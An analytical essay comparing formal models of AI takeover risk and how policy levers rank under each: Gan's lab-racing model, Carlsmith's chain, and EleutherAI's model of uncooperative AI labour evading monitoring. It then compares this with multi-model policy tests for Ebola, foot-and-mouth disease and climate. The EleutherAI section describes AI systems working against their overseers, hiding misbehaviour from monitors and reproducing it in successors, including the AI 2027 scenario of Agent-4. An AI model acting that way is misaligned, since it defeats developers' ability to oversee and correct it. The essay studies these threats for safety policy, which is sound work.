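Both numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post about ways to slow down American AI companies. It follows up the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a wish list, not a prediction. The group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, and picks these numbers "for the sake of example". The example also assumes that there are three companies and that the chance of irreversible AI takeover would fall to around 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

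Gan fits the model to all of these numbers and uses the 40 percent to set how productive safety research is. Gan treats the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues and compute stops growing, and chooses the research productivity that makes this pause lower the 75 percent to 40 percent.

This reading is debatable because AI Futures Project expects the regime to provide more time for safety research and also to reward companies for withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing a safer but more expensive design. If some of the improvement comes from those choices, a month of safety research achieves less than Gan assumes, and so do the levers that work by adding time.

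### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

where $K$ is a lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and $x$ is the share that goes to capability research. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI speeds up research. The square root means that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Cutting research therefore delays AI less than one might expect: halving $x$ from 50 to 25 percent moves the end of takeoff from 18 months to 22.1.

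Safety knowledge, $S$, grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

where $s$ is the share of compute that goes to safety research and $\sigma$ is 0.086 a month. At the usual share of 5 percent, $y$ equals 1. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, so it continues even if $s$ falls to zero.

The hazard combines the two:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

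The state hazard, $h(F)$, is a rate per month, while the step hazard, $k(F)$, is a rate per unit of capability gained, which is why the equation multiplies it by speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits this distinction to Bostrom's work from 2014. Leaving safety knowledge aside, the total over the takeoff period is

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{dF/dt}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Speed appears only in the first integral, so halving it doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. In Gan's baseline, the state and step hazards each contribute half of the cumulative hazard of 1.39. If labs moved at half speed but knew no more at each level than before, the cumulative hazard would rise to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent.

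### Why the labs race

Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month would lower the cumulative hazard, and calls this the value of a month. When every lab puts half its compute into capability research, the value of a month is 0.083. Taking that month would clearly be good for the labs as a group, but a single lab sees it differently. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and arriving later costs it some of its chance at the commercial prize. It slows down only if the value of a month exceeds

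$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = 3 \times 0.0025 + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.0825$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. As before, $\kappa$ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. A common limit that serves the labs' joint interest keeps slowing them until the value of a month falls to $r$, or 0.0025. That is 33 times lower, and it explains why the best common limit is so strict.

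The limit cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, but the labs still finish in 69 months because compute doubles 11.5 times over that period, growing about 2,900-fold. Gan assumes that this growth continues whatever the rules are, but investors might buy fewer chips if labs could barely use them to build better AI.

### Five levers at 18 and 36 months

Gan refits the 36-month version so that the labs again choose to race at 50 percent research. The catastrophe probabilities are:

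| Lever | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Common limit on research | 6% | 4% |
| No contest for a commercial prize | 12% | 10% |
| Common limit, at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 43% |
| 25% safety share at every lab | 53.6% | not re-run |
| One lab alone slows to the common limit's pace | 57% | not re-run |
| None (racing) | 75% | 75% (refitted) |

"No contest" is a thought experiment in which the prize goes to a lab at random. An ideal open-source policy, under which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, has a stronger effect in the model. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances everyone's AI, so the labs slow down to the pace of the common limit. Gan notes that real releases would fall short of this ideal because labs publish late, keep some work private and also inform foreign rivals.

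Unilateral restraint achieves 27 percent of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three labs, because the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent research. Even a mild limit of 10 percent research on all three labs does better, giving a catastrophe probability of 52 percent, compared with 57 percent when one lab almost stops.

The levers that Gan re-ran do slightly better with a longer takeoff. Spreading the same total danger over more months makes each month at a given capability less dangerous, so waiting adds less risk.

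Their stable order is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because most of it follows from the equations. Gan proves that if the value of a month rises with research speed, labs go slowest under the common limit, faster without a contest and fastest when racing. The limit with a 12-month cap is the common limit with less delay, so it must do worse than the uncapped version. Only the comparison between no contest and the capped limit could have gone either way, and the gap there was always wide. In the shorter takeoff, labs take 55 months to finish without a contest, compared with 30 under the capped limit.

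### The levers missing from the test

A higher safety share is the lever most likely to benefit from a longer takeoff, because its effect accumulates. If the labs kept their pace, the extra learning would cut the hazard at the end of the takeoff to 38 percent of its baseline over 18 months and to 15 percent over 36 months. The capped limit adds 12 months of ordinary learning in both cases, which cuts the final hazard to about 36 percent of its baseline.

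Gan's equations are enough to calculate the missing result. For any lever that applies equally to all the labs, they reduce to

$$H = \int_0^1 0.381\,e^{2.197F}\left[\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{f_0(F)}{f(F)} + \frac{1}{2}\right]e^{\sigma[t_0(F) - y\,t(F)]}\,dF$$

Here $t_0(F)$ and $f_0(F)$ are the date and speed at which racing labs pass capability $F$ without the lever, and $t(F)$ and $f(F)$ are the same quantities with it. The term before the bracket is the original hazard at each level. The bracket scales state hazard by the time spent at that level and leaves step hazard unchanged, and the last factor accounts for the difference in safety knowledge.

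At 18 months this formula reproduces Gan's 53.6 percent for the safety share. At 36 months it gives 32 percent, well below the capped limit's 43, so the two levers swap ranks. At 24 months the safety share is at 46 percent and the capped limit at 45, which puts the swap at about 25 months. An approximate version of the calculation gives about 57 percent for unilateral restraint, which still ranks last.

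A takeoff of 25 months is well within the range that forecasters consider plausible, so anyone choosing between these two levers needs a view on both timing and how labs would respond. In Gan's model, labs with a 25 percent safety share put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, which they can do because the model ignores revenue during takeoff. If they stayed at 50 percent research, the safety share would give 46 percent even in the 18-month case, slightly better than the capped limit. A weaker response by the labs would therefore lower the switching point, possibly to less than 18 months.

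### Shorter takeoffs

The refit fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months because the value of a month is lower in them. That value is the hazard that extra knowledge removes minus the hazard that extra exposure adds. At 50 percent research, the knowledge part is almost the same for a 9-month takeoff (0.110) as for an 18-month one (0.108). But the exposure part is 0.064 for the 9-month takeoff and 0.026 for the 18-month one, because the same danger is concentrated in half the time.

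With a 9-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at 16 percent research and falls at higher speeds. Fitting $\kappa$ to 50 percent would then find each lab's worst choice instead of its best. A lab whose rivals stayed at 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or going as fast as it could. This matters in practice because Gan reports that some of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period are as short as 9 months.

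Gan's alternative is to keep $\kappa$ at 0.075 for every takeoff length and let the labs choose a new speed. That seems reasonable, because the market's reward for a head start needn't depend on how long takeoff lasts. The results are:

| Full-speed takeoff | Racing | No contest | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 77% | 16% | 10% |
| 12 months | 79% | 14% | 8% |
| 18 months | 75% | 12% | 6% |
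| 24 months | 70% | 11% | 5% |
| 36 months | 66% | 10% | 4% |

The labs race at 95 percent research in the two shortest takeoffs and at 33 percent in the longest. Comparing only the refitted versions would hide this difference.

### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

The gap between racing and the common limit is 69 points, because labs compete for a prize and because each lab ignores two thirds of the hazard its research adds. The share of the gap attributed to the competition depends on which cause the modeler removes first.

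Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab instead first has to count all of the hazard it adds, perhaps because of a liability law, the catastrophe probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. Compared with a lab that counts all of the hazard, a lab that counts a third of it gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

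Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent, which rises to 69 percent with a 36-month takeoff. The average is less useful for choosing a lever, because the 91 percent figure applies to a government that plans to act only on the contest and the 39 percent figure applies to one that already has a strong liability law.

Gan varies the other inputs one at a time and finds that removing the contest first closes between 69 and 96 percent of the gap. The lowest figure comes from refitting the model to a racing probability of 25 percent. The contest's share is 83 percent with five labs and 89 percent with compute doubling every 20 months. Below a racing probability of about 11.8 percent, the fit fails again because the danger is too small to hold labs back to 50 percent research, even without a prize. These checks test the contest's share, but they don't show whether the safety share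 or unilateral restraint would change rank.

### When delay adds danger

Slowing down can raise the risk even while safety research makes progress. Suppose that AI is equally dangerous at every capability level and that there is no step hazard. The cumulative hazard is then

$$H = \int_0^T h\,e^{-\sigma t}\,dt = \frac{h}{\sigma}\left(1 - e^{-\sigma T}\right)$$

which always grows with $T$. With $h$ at 2 percent a month and Gan's value for $\sigma$, the catastrophe probability is 16.7 percent if takeoff lasts 18 months and 19.9 percent if it lasts 36. The extra months add exposure, and no more dangerous AI comes later for the extra knowledge to protect against.

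In Gan's baseline, danger rises steeply with capability, so delay usually helps. If safety research produces nothing, a slower pace no longer helps, and even labs acting together would not slow down. But if safety research is only a quarter less productive than in the baseline, the probability of catastrophe is still 7 percent under the common limit, compared with 89 percent under racing.

The mix of state and step hazard has little effect on the probability under the common limit. As state hazard's share of the total rises from 25 to 75 percent, that probability rises from 4.6 to 7.0 percent. When the share is above about 79 percent, Gan can't fit the race at 50 percent research.

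### When the danger outlasts the first arrival

All of these results assume that the danger ends when a lab reaches the last milestone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, relaxes this in a model of two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and keeps racing whatever the leader does. In the main version, all danger ends as soon as either country reaches the last milestone. In the other version, each country remains dangerous until it gets there itself. The change reorders the leader's levers:

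| What the leader does | Danger ends at first arrival | Danger ends separately in each country |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 67% |
| Races | 80% | 99% |

The 12-month pause falls from first place in the main version to third in the second, while the 0.85 percent research share rises from fourth to first. After a pause, the leader finishes before the follower's most dangerous months, which only the second version includes. With a research share of 0.85 percent, the leader moves at about the slowest pace that still lets it finish first, so the follower arrives at almost the same time and the second version adds almost no danger.

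Gan also reruns the two-country model with a 36-month takeoff, using the version in which all danger ends at the first arrival. Pauses do worse in this run. If the leader alone pauses, starting at the best time, the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent instead of 29, and the best start moves from month 0 to month 14.8. If both countries pause for 36 months, the probability is 10.3 percent instead of 2.3. The follower accounts for 8.9 of those 10.3 points because its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. An agreement that also raised the follower's safety research to the leader's level would lower the probability to 1.5 percent.

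## What do models with other timing structures show?

In every version of Gan's model, catastrophe is a random event that can happen while AI improves. In another modeler's version of timing, the outcome depends on whether catastrophe or alignment comes first, and a third model tracks the slow growth of AI labour that works against its overseers.

### From a chain to a race

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The steps are that it becomes possible to build AI that can plan and act strategically; people have strong incentives to build it; AI that stays under control is much harder to build than AI that doesn't; some of the AI in use seeks power; that AI gains enough power to disempower humanity; and this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.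 If each probability were 70 percent, the risk would be $0.7^6$, or about 12 percent.

Multiplying the six probabilities assumes that six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Nate Soares argued in 2022 for the reverse structure, in which catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it. If safety has six requirements, each with a 70 percent chance of being met, the risk of catastrophe is 88 percent.

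Carlsmith's chain has a deadline of 2070 but no dates within it, so it can't represent whether alignment is solved before or after a catastrophe. An early attempt to change this, entered in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, kept Carlsmith's steps, gave each one a duration, and simulated three competing events: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment that removes the risk completely, and another disaster such as a pandemic or lasting totalitarian rule. Whichever happens first decides the outcome.

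The inputs came from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. Respondents put the chance of catastrophe, given that advanced AI is invented, at 17.8 percent, including 9.7 percent for AI out of human control. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how they were asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of them expected alignment to come first, but in a model that used only the medians it would always arrive too late. The author therefore ran thousands of races with dates drawn at random from the answers.

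The author kept the probability of each step at its survey average so that only the new structure could change the result. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, though the author writes in one place that it increased by about 30 percent, which is clearly a slip. Part of the drop occurred because other disasters happened first, so the total risk to people in the model fell by less than 3.1 percentage points.

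For a lever ranking, the more important change is that delay affects the risk. In the race model, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk because people have longer to solve alignment. Delay has no effect in the chain model unless the modeler lowers one of the six probabilities by hand. The race model may overstate the benefit of delay, though, because it assumes that alignment research advances as time passes even when there's no advanced AI to study.

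In an exploratory version, alignment can also win if researchers develop a reliable test for misaligned AI before anyone exposes the AI to high-risk inputs. This moves a lot more probability from catastrophe to alignment. Developing such tests sooner would have no effect in the main version but might be very valuable in this one.

The author has taught modelling in health economics, claims no expertise in AI risk, and lists many weaknesses. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and the author treated respondents who gave no date for alignment as thinking it impossible. The model treats alignment as a single discovery limited only by time, and it leaves out how governments might respond as the danger grows. The author claims that the race suits questions involving dates, not that it is better than Carlsmith's chain in general. The inputs are four years old, and many forecasters now expect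 advanced AI much sooner. The author found that the race structure matters less when catastrophe comes early.

### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI's 2026 model, written mainly by David Johnston, describes the AI labour that helps build the next generation of AI. It has no catastrophe event. Cooperative labour helps people oversee AI and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour is work that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce more of its kind. The model classifies tasks rather than systems, so one AI system can do both kinds of labour. The outcome is $q$, the uncooperative share of all AI labour, and EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk.

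Uncooperative labour has two sources. People and cooperative AI produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and existing uncooperative AI reproduces itself. Developers find and fix a fraction $f$ of it. With the same leakage rate $k$ for people and AI, the new uncooperative labour is

$$F_u = (1-f)\,\big[k\,(1-q+h) + g\,q\big]$$

where $h$ is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, and $g$ is how well uncooperative AI reproduces compared with cooperative AI. The central estimate of $g$ is 1, so neither has an advantage. If $F$ is all new labour of both kinds, the share moves towards $F_u/F$:

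$$\frac{dq}{dz} = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones, but doesn't affect where the share ends up. The clock, $z$, is the logarithm of total AI labour. It advances by one unit when AI labour grows 2.7-fold, which takes about seven months if AI labour doubles every five months.

The fraction $f$ depends on a second contest, between monitoring and evasion. People and cooperative AI improve monitoring. Evasion grows because uncooperative AI works on it and because bigger, more automated systems are harder to watch. If $m$ and $e$ are the accumulated stocks of monitoring and evasion, monitoring covers $m/(m+e)$ of the misbehaviour, and developers have fixed only part of what it covers.

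EleutherAI estimates from published audits that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 percent of cases, and assumes they see half of all misbehaviour, so $q$ starts at 5 percent. Developers have fixed 56 percent of the problems they know about, which makes $f$ 28 percent. A leakage rate of 6.2 percent then keeps the share roughly steady for now.

If policy doesn't change, the share climbs to about 25 percent and stays there. At that level, leakage contributes 0.047 and reproduction 0.25, for a total of 0.297. Developers intercept about 19 percent of this, which leaves 0.240. All new labour comes to 0.96, because filtering destroys some work, and 0.240 divided by 0.96 is 0.25, the same share as before.

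Automation makes it rise fivefold without any increase in leakage. Today human labour counts for about five times as much as AI labour, so uncooperative AI has little influence over its successors. As AI takes over the work, this influence grows, and the extra evasion lowers $f$.

No single moment decides the outcome. AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, and nothing special happens at that point. The share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after the overtaking and 20 percent more than five years after it. When EleutherAI draws the uncertain parameters at random, the timing varies widely. Among the runs that end above 20 percent, the fastest quarter pass 20 percent within five months of the overtaking, and the slowest quarter take more than three years. In 35 percent of all runs, the share ends below 10 percent.

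EleutherAI infers that developers should build oversight that keeps repairing itself, rather than aim only to reach some handover point in good shape. That seems sensible, but the smooth path is partly an assumption, because the leakage and reproduction rates never change within a run. EleutherAI notes that a jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure.

### Which levers work when leakage is constant

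Tripling monitoring effort cuts the long-run share from 25 percent to just under 10. Tripling the rate at which developers fix known problems cuts it to 12.5 percent, according to the published equations, and matching the monitoring result takes about six times the current fix rate. Monitoring does better because developers can't fix problems nobody has found, and even an unlimited fix rate leaves the share at about 8 percent. Equal multiples may have very different costs, however, so this comparison doesn't rank the two by value for money.

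Halving the leakage rate would also bring the share to just under 10 percent. EleutherAI treats a lower leakage rate mainly as a way the world might be easier than expected, because it counts most safety work as monitoring or fixing.

Once AI does most of the work, the uncooperative share approaches the same long-run level regardless of where it starts or how careful human developers are. A one-year monitoring surge would therefore rank near the bottom.

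Slowing AI down can't appear in this ranking, because of how the model measures time. EleutherAI assumes that one factor, $\Lambda$, sets the pace at which both pools grow. Leaving aside the replacement of old systems,

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \Lambda\,(F_u - qF), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \Lambda F$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $\Lambda$, so a fast takeoff and a slow one pass through the same shares at different speeds. This holds only if monitoring and fixing speed up and slow down along with AI.

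Fixes might not slow down along with AI growth. EleutherAI sets the fix rate by dividing the five months in which AI labour doubles by the roughly four months in which a known kind of misbehaviour halves across successive Anthropic models. If the four months depend on people and stay the same whatever the pace of AI, a slowdown that stretched the doubling time from 5 months to 30 would raise the fix rate sixfold, enough to bring the share down to about 10 percent. The slowdown is therefore about as good as tripling monitoring if fixes follow the calendar, but useless if they follow AI growth.

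Constant rates also leave out good and bad periods. For example, uncooperative AI might find a new way to spread and use it until developers block it. When EleutherAI lets leakage and reproduction fluctuate, the fraction of runs that stay below 10 percent falls from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, depending on the size and shape of the fluctuations. It falls because an unlucky period can do permanent damage, while a lucky one adds little lasting safety.

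The average rate of reproduction might also rise steadily. If some kinds of uncooperative behaviour reproduce at higher rates than others, they make up more of the pool with each generation, which raises the average.

### A sudden rise in leakage

EleutherAI compares its constant leakage with *AI 2027*, where accidental misalignment rises sharply and later falls. In that scenario, an AI called Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check. It makes some effort to align its successor, Agent-4, but fails, and Agent-4 works against its developers. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 90 percent, so almost all of cooperative AI's work on its successors goes into uncooperative AI.

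The ranking of the levers can depend on whether leakage is constant or sudden. The table shows the long-run uncooperative share under each assumption. EleutherAI reports results for no lever, for tripled monitoring with constant leakage, and for the two thirtyfold changes together after a jump. The other figures follow from its equations. The second row represents any measure that prevents the jump and changes nothing else, such as using only AI designs whose reasoning people can read.

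| Lever | Leakage stays at 6.2% | Leakage jumps to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% |
| Preventing a jump | 25% | 25% |
| Monitoring × 3 | 10% | 100% |
| Monitoring × 30 | 5% | 82% |
| Fix rate × 30 | 8% | 100% |
| Monitoring and fix rate × 30 | 0.4% | 11% |

Tripling monitoring beats prevention if leakage is constant but loses to it if leakage jumps. This reversal is partly built in, since prevention targets jumps and can't help in a model without any. But a modeler who tested only constant leakage would miss it. The table also shows that a team could wrongly reject both monitoring and fixing after a jump by testing them one at a time.

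EleutherAI finds close to a thirtyfold improvement in the successful ending of *AI 2027*. The company there slows AI progress to about a tenth of its former pace, which gives ten times as long for safety work at each stage. It also puts perhaps ten times as much effort into safety. If results grow with the square root of effort, the extra effort multiplies them by about 3.2, and the tenfold increase in time brings the total to about 32. EleutherAI calls the match surprising, given how loosely the scenario specifies these numbers.

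The successful ending also includes an alignment breakthrough, which might bring leakage close to zero. Even then, the uncooperative share of AI labour would fall slowly. If the share were half when leakage stopped, it would fall in the equations by only about five percentage points with each doubling of AI labour. If leakage merely returned to 6.2 percent, the share would fall by about one point per doubling. Levers that act before the jump therefore have a large advantage over those that try to reduce the share afterwards.

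The exact figures above 10 percent deserve little trust because EleutherAI leaves out the possibility that a large uncooperative pool might sabotage the cooperative one, or that alarmed developers might move most of their resources into safety.

People trying to stop a sudden jump can probably see it. New uncooperative AI needs time to develop ways of hiding, so observed misbehaviour rises before monitoring weakens. This favours the ability to halt or roll back development quickly. With constant leakage, the warning is less clear. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent. But every good run has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's, so a lever used only after an alarm, unlike steady spending on monitoring, would sometimes come too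 late.

EleutherAI thinks that leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in *AI 2027*. Its model keeps the leakage rate constant but allows for an expected rise by treating all of today's misbehaviour as able to reproduce itself, although hardly any of it can yet. If only a tenth of misbehaviour ever gains that ability, the long-run share is about 1.5 percent, and the central path is safe by EleutherAI's standard without any new lever.

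### Published tests of lever rankings

Changing the timing structure can clearly change the level of risk, but neither model fully tests a lever ranking. The contest entry compared only dates for the invention of AI. EleutherAI compared several levers under constant leakage but calculated only one combined response to the jump. The two sets of results also can't be compared directly, because the contest entry's race model gives a probability of catastrophe and EleutherAI's equations give a share of labour.

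EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language introduction to the model, claims that even simple models can separate the levers that matter from those that don't. This may be true within one timing structure, but a slowdown looks irrelevant in EleutherAI's model mainly because of its timing assumptions. A policymaker who took that result at face value could discard a useful lever.

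No published takeover study appears to have re-run a full lever ranking under several timing structures. The search for one was narrow and mostly covered papers since June 2025, so an older or more obscure test may exist.

The closest example is Gan's two-country model, which changes both when the danger ends and how long takeoff lasts. That change raises the probability of catastrophe under a 24-month pause by both countries from 7 percent to 79 percent. Gan also finds that some rules for domestic labs backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in takeoff, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous stage. Adding a rival may therefore change a domestic ranking of levers, even if the takeoff period stays the same.

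Gan also compared two sources of extra safety compute, customers and capability research, across takeoff lengths. The better source is the one that reduces more danger per unit of service that customers lose. After a 9-month takeoff, customers are the better source if they can use more than 60.6 percent of the lab's compute. This threshold is 63.5 percent after an 18-month takeoff and 60.9 percent after a 36-month takeoff. The choice between the sources therefore barely depends on takeoff length, though the test doesn't cover a gradual takeover.

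Other recent work does not include a structural test. Gan's three-lab model has a 36-month rerun, but it uses the same equations. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a risk ceiling and a development deadline are compatible if the productivity of safety research is uncertain, but it treats that productivity as a parameter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes several routes to catastrophe and discusses which assumptions each one needs, but it explicitly does not rank those assumptions or provide calibrated sensitivities.

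The computing required has probably not held such tests back. Gan and EleutherAI both provide versions of their models that run in a web browser, where readers can change parameters in seconds. Most structural changes, however, would need someone willing to write new equations.

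## How well do policy rankings survive a change of model in other fields?

Epidemiologists and climate economists have run the kind of test that is missing for AI takeover. They evaluated one list of policies in many models and checked whether the same policies ranked highest in each.

### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which reached 28,646 cases, differed so much that people argued about whether the models were useful. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) examined whether the models still agreed on what to do. They rewrote 37 published models in a common program and simulated five interventions in each: cutting transmission at funerals, in the community or in hospitals, getting more patients into hospital, and lowering the death rate. Each intervention changed its target by 30 percent, and every run began with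 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000.

With no intervention, the models projected from 184 to 9,887 cases. Yet cutting funeral transmission ranked first in 22 of the 37 models, and cutting community transmission ranked first in 10. Cutting funeral transmission was in the top two in 29 models, and cutting community transmission was in the top two in 33. Hospitalizing more patients did not rank first in any model.

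Some of this impressive agreement comes from how Li and colleagues filled gaps in the models. Every model moves people through stages of illness, but only some have separate stages for hospital patients and for bodies awaiting burial. Models without a funeral stage can't simulate safer burials directly, so Li and colleagues reduced overall transmission in those models by the share that funerals would normally contribute. They calculated that share from the average parameters of the eight models that have both the hospital and funeral stages.

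The published counts imply this split:

| Type of model | Models | Funerals ranked first | Something else first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extra stage | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital stage only | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Funeral stage, with or without hospital | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The 17 simplest models all use the same borrowed shares, so their rankings of funerals against community transmission could hardly differ, and together they amount to little more than one independent result. Of the 15 models that simulate funerals directly, only one ranks funerals first, while nine or ten rank community transmission first. Funerals stay far ahead if any one model is removed, but removing all 17 of the simplest models puts community transmission ahead by 10 to 5.

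Li and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of missing stages may make the comparison less fair. They also report that community transmission ranks first in six of the eight complete models. Funerals evidently rank higher when those eight models' parameters are averaged, probably because a few of the models give funerals a very large role.

The winner also depends on how one combines the models. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* (Probert, Nicol and colleagues, 2022) used four voting systems to combine the same 37 models' rankings of the interventions. Funerals won under all four, though only by 197 points to 191 under the Borda count, which also gives points for lower places. When the paper averaged the projected caseloads instead, community transmission came first. (The abstract says the two approaches agree, but the results section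 reports this reversal.) Averaging gives more influence to models in which the choice of intervention changes the caseload a lot, whereas voting counts every model equally, even one in which the top two interventions are nearly tied.

### What is it worth to know the right model?

Li and colleagues measured how much the remaining disagreement matters. Let $C_{a,j}$ be the number of cases with intervention $a$ in model $j$, and let $p_j$ be the probability that model $j$ is right. Someone who has to act without knowing the right model picks the intervention with the lowest average caseload. Someone who knows it can pick the best intervention for that model. The expected value of perfect information is the difference between the two:

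$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \min_a \sum_j p_j C_{a,j} \;-\; \sum_j p_j \min_a C_{a,j}$$

If all 37 models are equally likely, knowing which one is right would reduce the caseload by 11 percent. Li and colleagues then grouped the models by type of structure and by outbreak size. Learning only the right type of structure would provide 82 percent of that benefit, compared with 12 percent for learning only which of four size ranges the outbreak falls in. The public argument about the size of the outbreak therefore had little bearing on the choice of intervention.

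The same calculation works for the invented takeover example. If the early, even and late patterns are equally likely, research is the best single choice, with an average catastrophe probability of 34.4 percent. Someone who knew the pattern would pick the surge if danger came early and research otherwise, for an average of 29.5 percent, so perfect information lowers the average by 4.9 points. Learning only whether the danger comes early also lowers it by 4.9 points, because research is best in both of the other cases. Learning only whether it comes late lowers the average by 1.8 points.

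### Why models can agree on the order and not the size

In simple epidemic models, the final number of cases depends on $R_0$, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If $z$ is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, then

$$z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$$

Suppose half of all transmission happens in the community, 30 percent at funerals and 20 percent in hospitals. Cutting community transmission by 30 percent lowers $R_0$ by 15 percent, while the same cut at funerals lowers it by 9 percent and in hospitals by 6 percent. Two modelers who accept these invented shares but disagree about $R_0$ would get the following numbers of cases in a population of 10,000:

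| Intervention | $R_0$ = 1.5 | $R_0$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,830 | 9,400 |
| Community transmission cut by 30% | 3,980 | 8,990 |
| Funeral transmission cut by 30% | 4,820 | 9,190 |
| Hospital transmission cut by 30% | 5,190 | 9,270 |

The order is the same in both columns, although the community measure prevents 1,850 cases in one and only 410 in the other.

The ranking changes if modelers disagree about the share of transmission in each setting. If 50 percent occurred at funerals and 30 percent in the community, the top two interventions would swap places at any $R_0$ above 1 that leaves a sizeable epidemic. Ebola models with different structures differ in these shares, which is probably why Li and colleagues found more disagreement between types of model than within them.

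Takeover timing follows the same pattern. In the invented example, doubling the hazard in every month left the levers in the same order, but moving the hazard to different months rearranged them. The ranking depends on the share of the hazard that falls in the first year, as the ranking of Ebola interventions depends on the share of transmission that happens at funerals.

A ranking can also fail because nobody knows how strong the policies are. When Li and colleagues raised the cut in community transmission to 50 percent and left the other interventions at 30 percent, reducing community transmission ranked first in 32 of the 37 models. When they instead assumed an 80 percent cut in transmission at funerals, that intervention ranked first in 31. The two hospital measures rarely ranked first even at full strength, so their low rank is much more secure than any intervention's first place.

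Interventions also differ in cost. A 30 percent cut in transmission may be cheap at funerals and very expensive across a whole community. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* adds uncertain effectiveness and limited budgets to a large set of Ebola models. The ranking then depends jointly on the model, the interventions' effectiveness and the budget. Better information could reduce the expected caseload by more than 50 percent, compared with the 11 percent that Li and colleagues found when they held effectiveness fixed.

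### Foot-and-mouth disease and the choice of goal

In *Ensemble Modelling and Structured Decision-making to Support Emergency Disease Management*, Webb, Ferrari and colleagues simulated an invented outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among livestock in Cumbria, in north-west England. They tested five control measures in three models that governments had developed or used for planning. The measures were killing the animals on infected farms only, also killing animals on farms that had been in contact with them, killing all livestock within 3 km of an infected farm, vaccinating within 3 km, and vaccinating within 10 km.

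If farmers need compensation only for animals killed because of infection, vaccinating within 10 km is the cheapest measure in all three models, although the number of cattle that die differs between them. If the goal is to end the outbreak quickly, killing animals within 3 km is the best measure in two models, and vaccinating within 10 km is the best in the third. A government that wanted a short outbreak would therefore need to know whether the disease behaves as it does in the third model, but could ignore the differences between the other two.

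Changing the goal has an even larger effect than changing the model. If the authorities later kill vaccinated animals too, and farmers need compensation for them, limited culling becomes the cheapest option on average. Probert and colleagues also find that the best policy depends on the goal, using 100 runs from each of four models of a Cumbria-like county. Vaccinating within 10 km is best for saving cattle in 42.1 percent of their 400 simulated votes, while killing within 3 km is best for ending the outbreak quickly in 55.9 percent. The evidence from the two studies overlaps, because the four models include all three that Webb and colleagues used.

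### A hundred climate models

The climate study compares whole schedules for cutting emissions instead of a short list of measures. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published parts. They used every combination of five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

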